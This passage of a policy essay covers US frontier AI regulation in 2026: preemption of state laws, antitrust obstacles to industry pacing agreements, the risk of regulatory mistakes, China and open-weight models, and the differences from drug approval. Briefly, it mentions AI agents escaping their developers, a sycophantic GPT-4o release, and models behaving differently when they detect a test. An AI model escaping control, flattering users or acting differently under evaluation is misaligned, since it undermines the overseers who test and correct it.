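That power could have helped during the attack on Hugging Face if anyone outside OpenAI had known enough to use it. It would not replace release review, because the Secretary probably could not have used it against the flattering version of GPT-4o or against GPT-6.1 Astra, which were faulty but not about to cause a catastrophe.

The most heated dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by the same two sponsors, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would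 instead make the federal requirements a minimum and allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A federal floor would provide a common minimum better than preempting state rules, because no developer could fall below it and states could still respond to new dangers. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze on state AI rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The industry responds that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure relies on the group's own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI.

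The White House has opposed state rules even when Republicans wrote them. In February 2026, it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports, and the bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Other bills go further. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation. Existing models can do both, so the bill's reach depends heavily on how many of the criteria a model must meet. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and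 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Two more bills would make it easier to sue over hacking by AI agents, which would strengthen the liability that Sacks relies on. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable, but he thinks liability alone is not enough.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overriding a veto by President Trump would also take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. Obernolte had not yet accepted Trahan's changes, which would also add disclosure and audits for AI that helps to build its successors. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan will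 have to introduce it again.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Developers could in theory agree on a pace among themselves instead of waiting for Congress. The obstacle is the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law that forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreed slowdown as a restriction of output or innovation, the kind of agreement antitrust law treats most strictly.

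A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a fairly similar argument.

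The legal risk depends on what companies do together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of cooperation that range from testing one another's models and sharing incident reports to an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that their statement does not necessarily settle questions about pace, capabilities or release dates, which a pacing agreement would have to cover.

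In his September essay, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Nine days after the essay, a lawsuit accused the four men's companies of an illegal agreement that could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). Public statements of support are weak evidence of a secret deal, but the suit shows that even talking about a slowdown can quickly bring companies to court.

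Companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have not been sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products, and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety.

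Kanter is right about safety measures that a company can take alone, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without asking anyone. His argument does not help with a danger that persists unless several companies hold back at once. Stanley Woodward, who now heads antitrust at the Justice Department, has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the department can tell a company whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. But even if the department said it would not, customers could still sue.

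For companies to agree on a slowdown without risking antitrust liability, Congress would have to pass an exemption that also blocks private lawsuits. Existing law gives only partial protection, mainly to joint research. A narrow exemption could cover agreements about when to train and release models that pose specified dangers. It could require a public authority to approve and supervise each agreement, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a few years. It would also need to be open to smaller developers, so that the largest could not use it against them.

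Legislation on pace would make most of this unnecessary, because a company that waits to comply with the law has not made an agreement with its rivals. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for such a law. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November depends more on an exemption than Amodei's does, because it relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. Anews reports that OpenAI, in arguing for those standards, cited the disadvantage its September pause had put it at against competitors.

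### Would the largest companies write the rules?

AI Central argues that if Congress turns the White House Accord into law, the signatories will have written the rules and will already meet them, while smaller and open-weight developers will have to pay to catch up. Most proposals try to avoid this by exempting small companies. Amodei would regulate only frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold excludes anyone who trains smaller models. But Lawfare reports that startups say revenue thresholds don't spare them the burden.

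Anthropic's lobbying is the stronger evidence for this objection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked Amodei's essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. The essay rejects broad preemption of state laws and asks for wider powers to block models. A fair test, which Bullock suggested, would be to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

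The accord required almost nothing of the largest companies that they weren't already doing. A regulator's veto over internal use, or a 90-day wait before using a new model for research, would burden the leading developers more than anyone else, so those provisions are poor tools for keeping out competitors.

### When a regulator makes mistakes

Regulators can mistakenly approve unsafe models or block safe ones. In his June essay, Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think reviewing models case by case will fail, because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do later. They fear companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with "a stamp of approval".

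In the example of six developers, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful model, the chance that at least one harmful model comes out is 47% if each developer acts alone. Suppose a regulator must also approve each model and has its own independent 10% chance of error. Each harmful model then has only a 1% chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one of the six does so falls to about 6%. But a good model from any one developer now has a 19% chance of being wrongly rejected, up from 10%.

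If the regulator relied on the developers' own tests and always made the same mistakes they did, the chance would stay at 47%, and Westover and Sheffield would be right about the stamp of approval. A regulator therefore needs its own tests and staff who can run them. A law that only required companies to submit their results would achieve much less.

A slow regulator also does harm by keeping useful models from the public. Amodei limits the power he proposes to specific severe risks and asks for safeguards against political favouritism. Favouritism is a serious danger when one official can stop a company's main product. Published criteria and quick appeals to a court would reduce that danger.

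### China and open-weight models

American rules would not stop Chinese developers. According to Diario TI, Amodei estimates that American developers are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he would protect that lead with controls on chip exports and on remote access to data centres. The waiting period would use up part of the lead. If a developer trained three much more capable models in a year and lost 30 days of work each time, it would lose 90 days, or half of a six-month lead. American developers could tolerate such a rule for a year or so, but it could not continue indefinitely without some restraint in China.

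Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke a race by rushing to win one. If they are right, slowing down is less risky than its opponents think. But other governments can only guess at China's intentions, which could change.

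The two countries set up a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, around the time of a state visit to Washington, and Amodei welcomed it. The channel could keep one side from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, and it gives officials some practice talking about AI. It does not limit what either country builds, and each side decides what to report.

Enforcing a limit would require verification. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Inspectors could count chips instead. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a data centre of that size is difficult to hide. But better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, and a developer could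 spread a run over several sites or improve an existing model with much less computing.

The United States has had trouble tracking even the chips its own companies sell. Lau and colleagues describe an investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. They also report that the Commerce Department did not act until November against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. An agreement with China could include inspections, which unilateral export controls lack. If *The Manhattan Trap* is right about trust, those inspections would not have to be perfect.

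Open-weight models are harder to regulate because people can download them from anywhere. A country can forbid its own developers to publish a dangerous model, but it can do little about one published abroad. Since the best open-weight models are probably several months behind the closed ones, rules for frontier developers can delay some kinds of misuse by about that long. That delay would give defenders time to repair their systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. The rules would protect for longer against accidents inside the companies they cover, because a foreign open-weight model does not make an American developer's agents more likely to escape.

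### How drug approval differs

No drug company can sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective. A company that takes longer over its trials may lose money and come second, but it does not lose the market to a competitor that skipped the trials. In the table for companies A and B, the law removes the option of cutting the review short.

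A company must also submit its plans to the FDA before it first tests a drug on people, and the agency can put the trial on hold. Amodei's rules for training and internal use would similarly cover AI systems before release, whereas most current law focuses on release.

Copying the drug approval system exactly would be a mistake. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. A drug's composition also stays fixed after approval, while Google launched four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. A workable system for AI would probably need full reviews for large gains in capability, quick reviews for small updates, and a limit on how many small updates can pass between full reviews.

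Drug regulators can also rely on trial methods refined over decades, whereas an AI model can behave differently when it detects a test. Even with the FDA's powers, an AI regulator would protect its own public less completely, because a badly guarded model released in another country can be used against people anywhere, while a badly tested drug mostly harms people in the country where it is sold.
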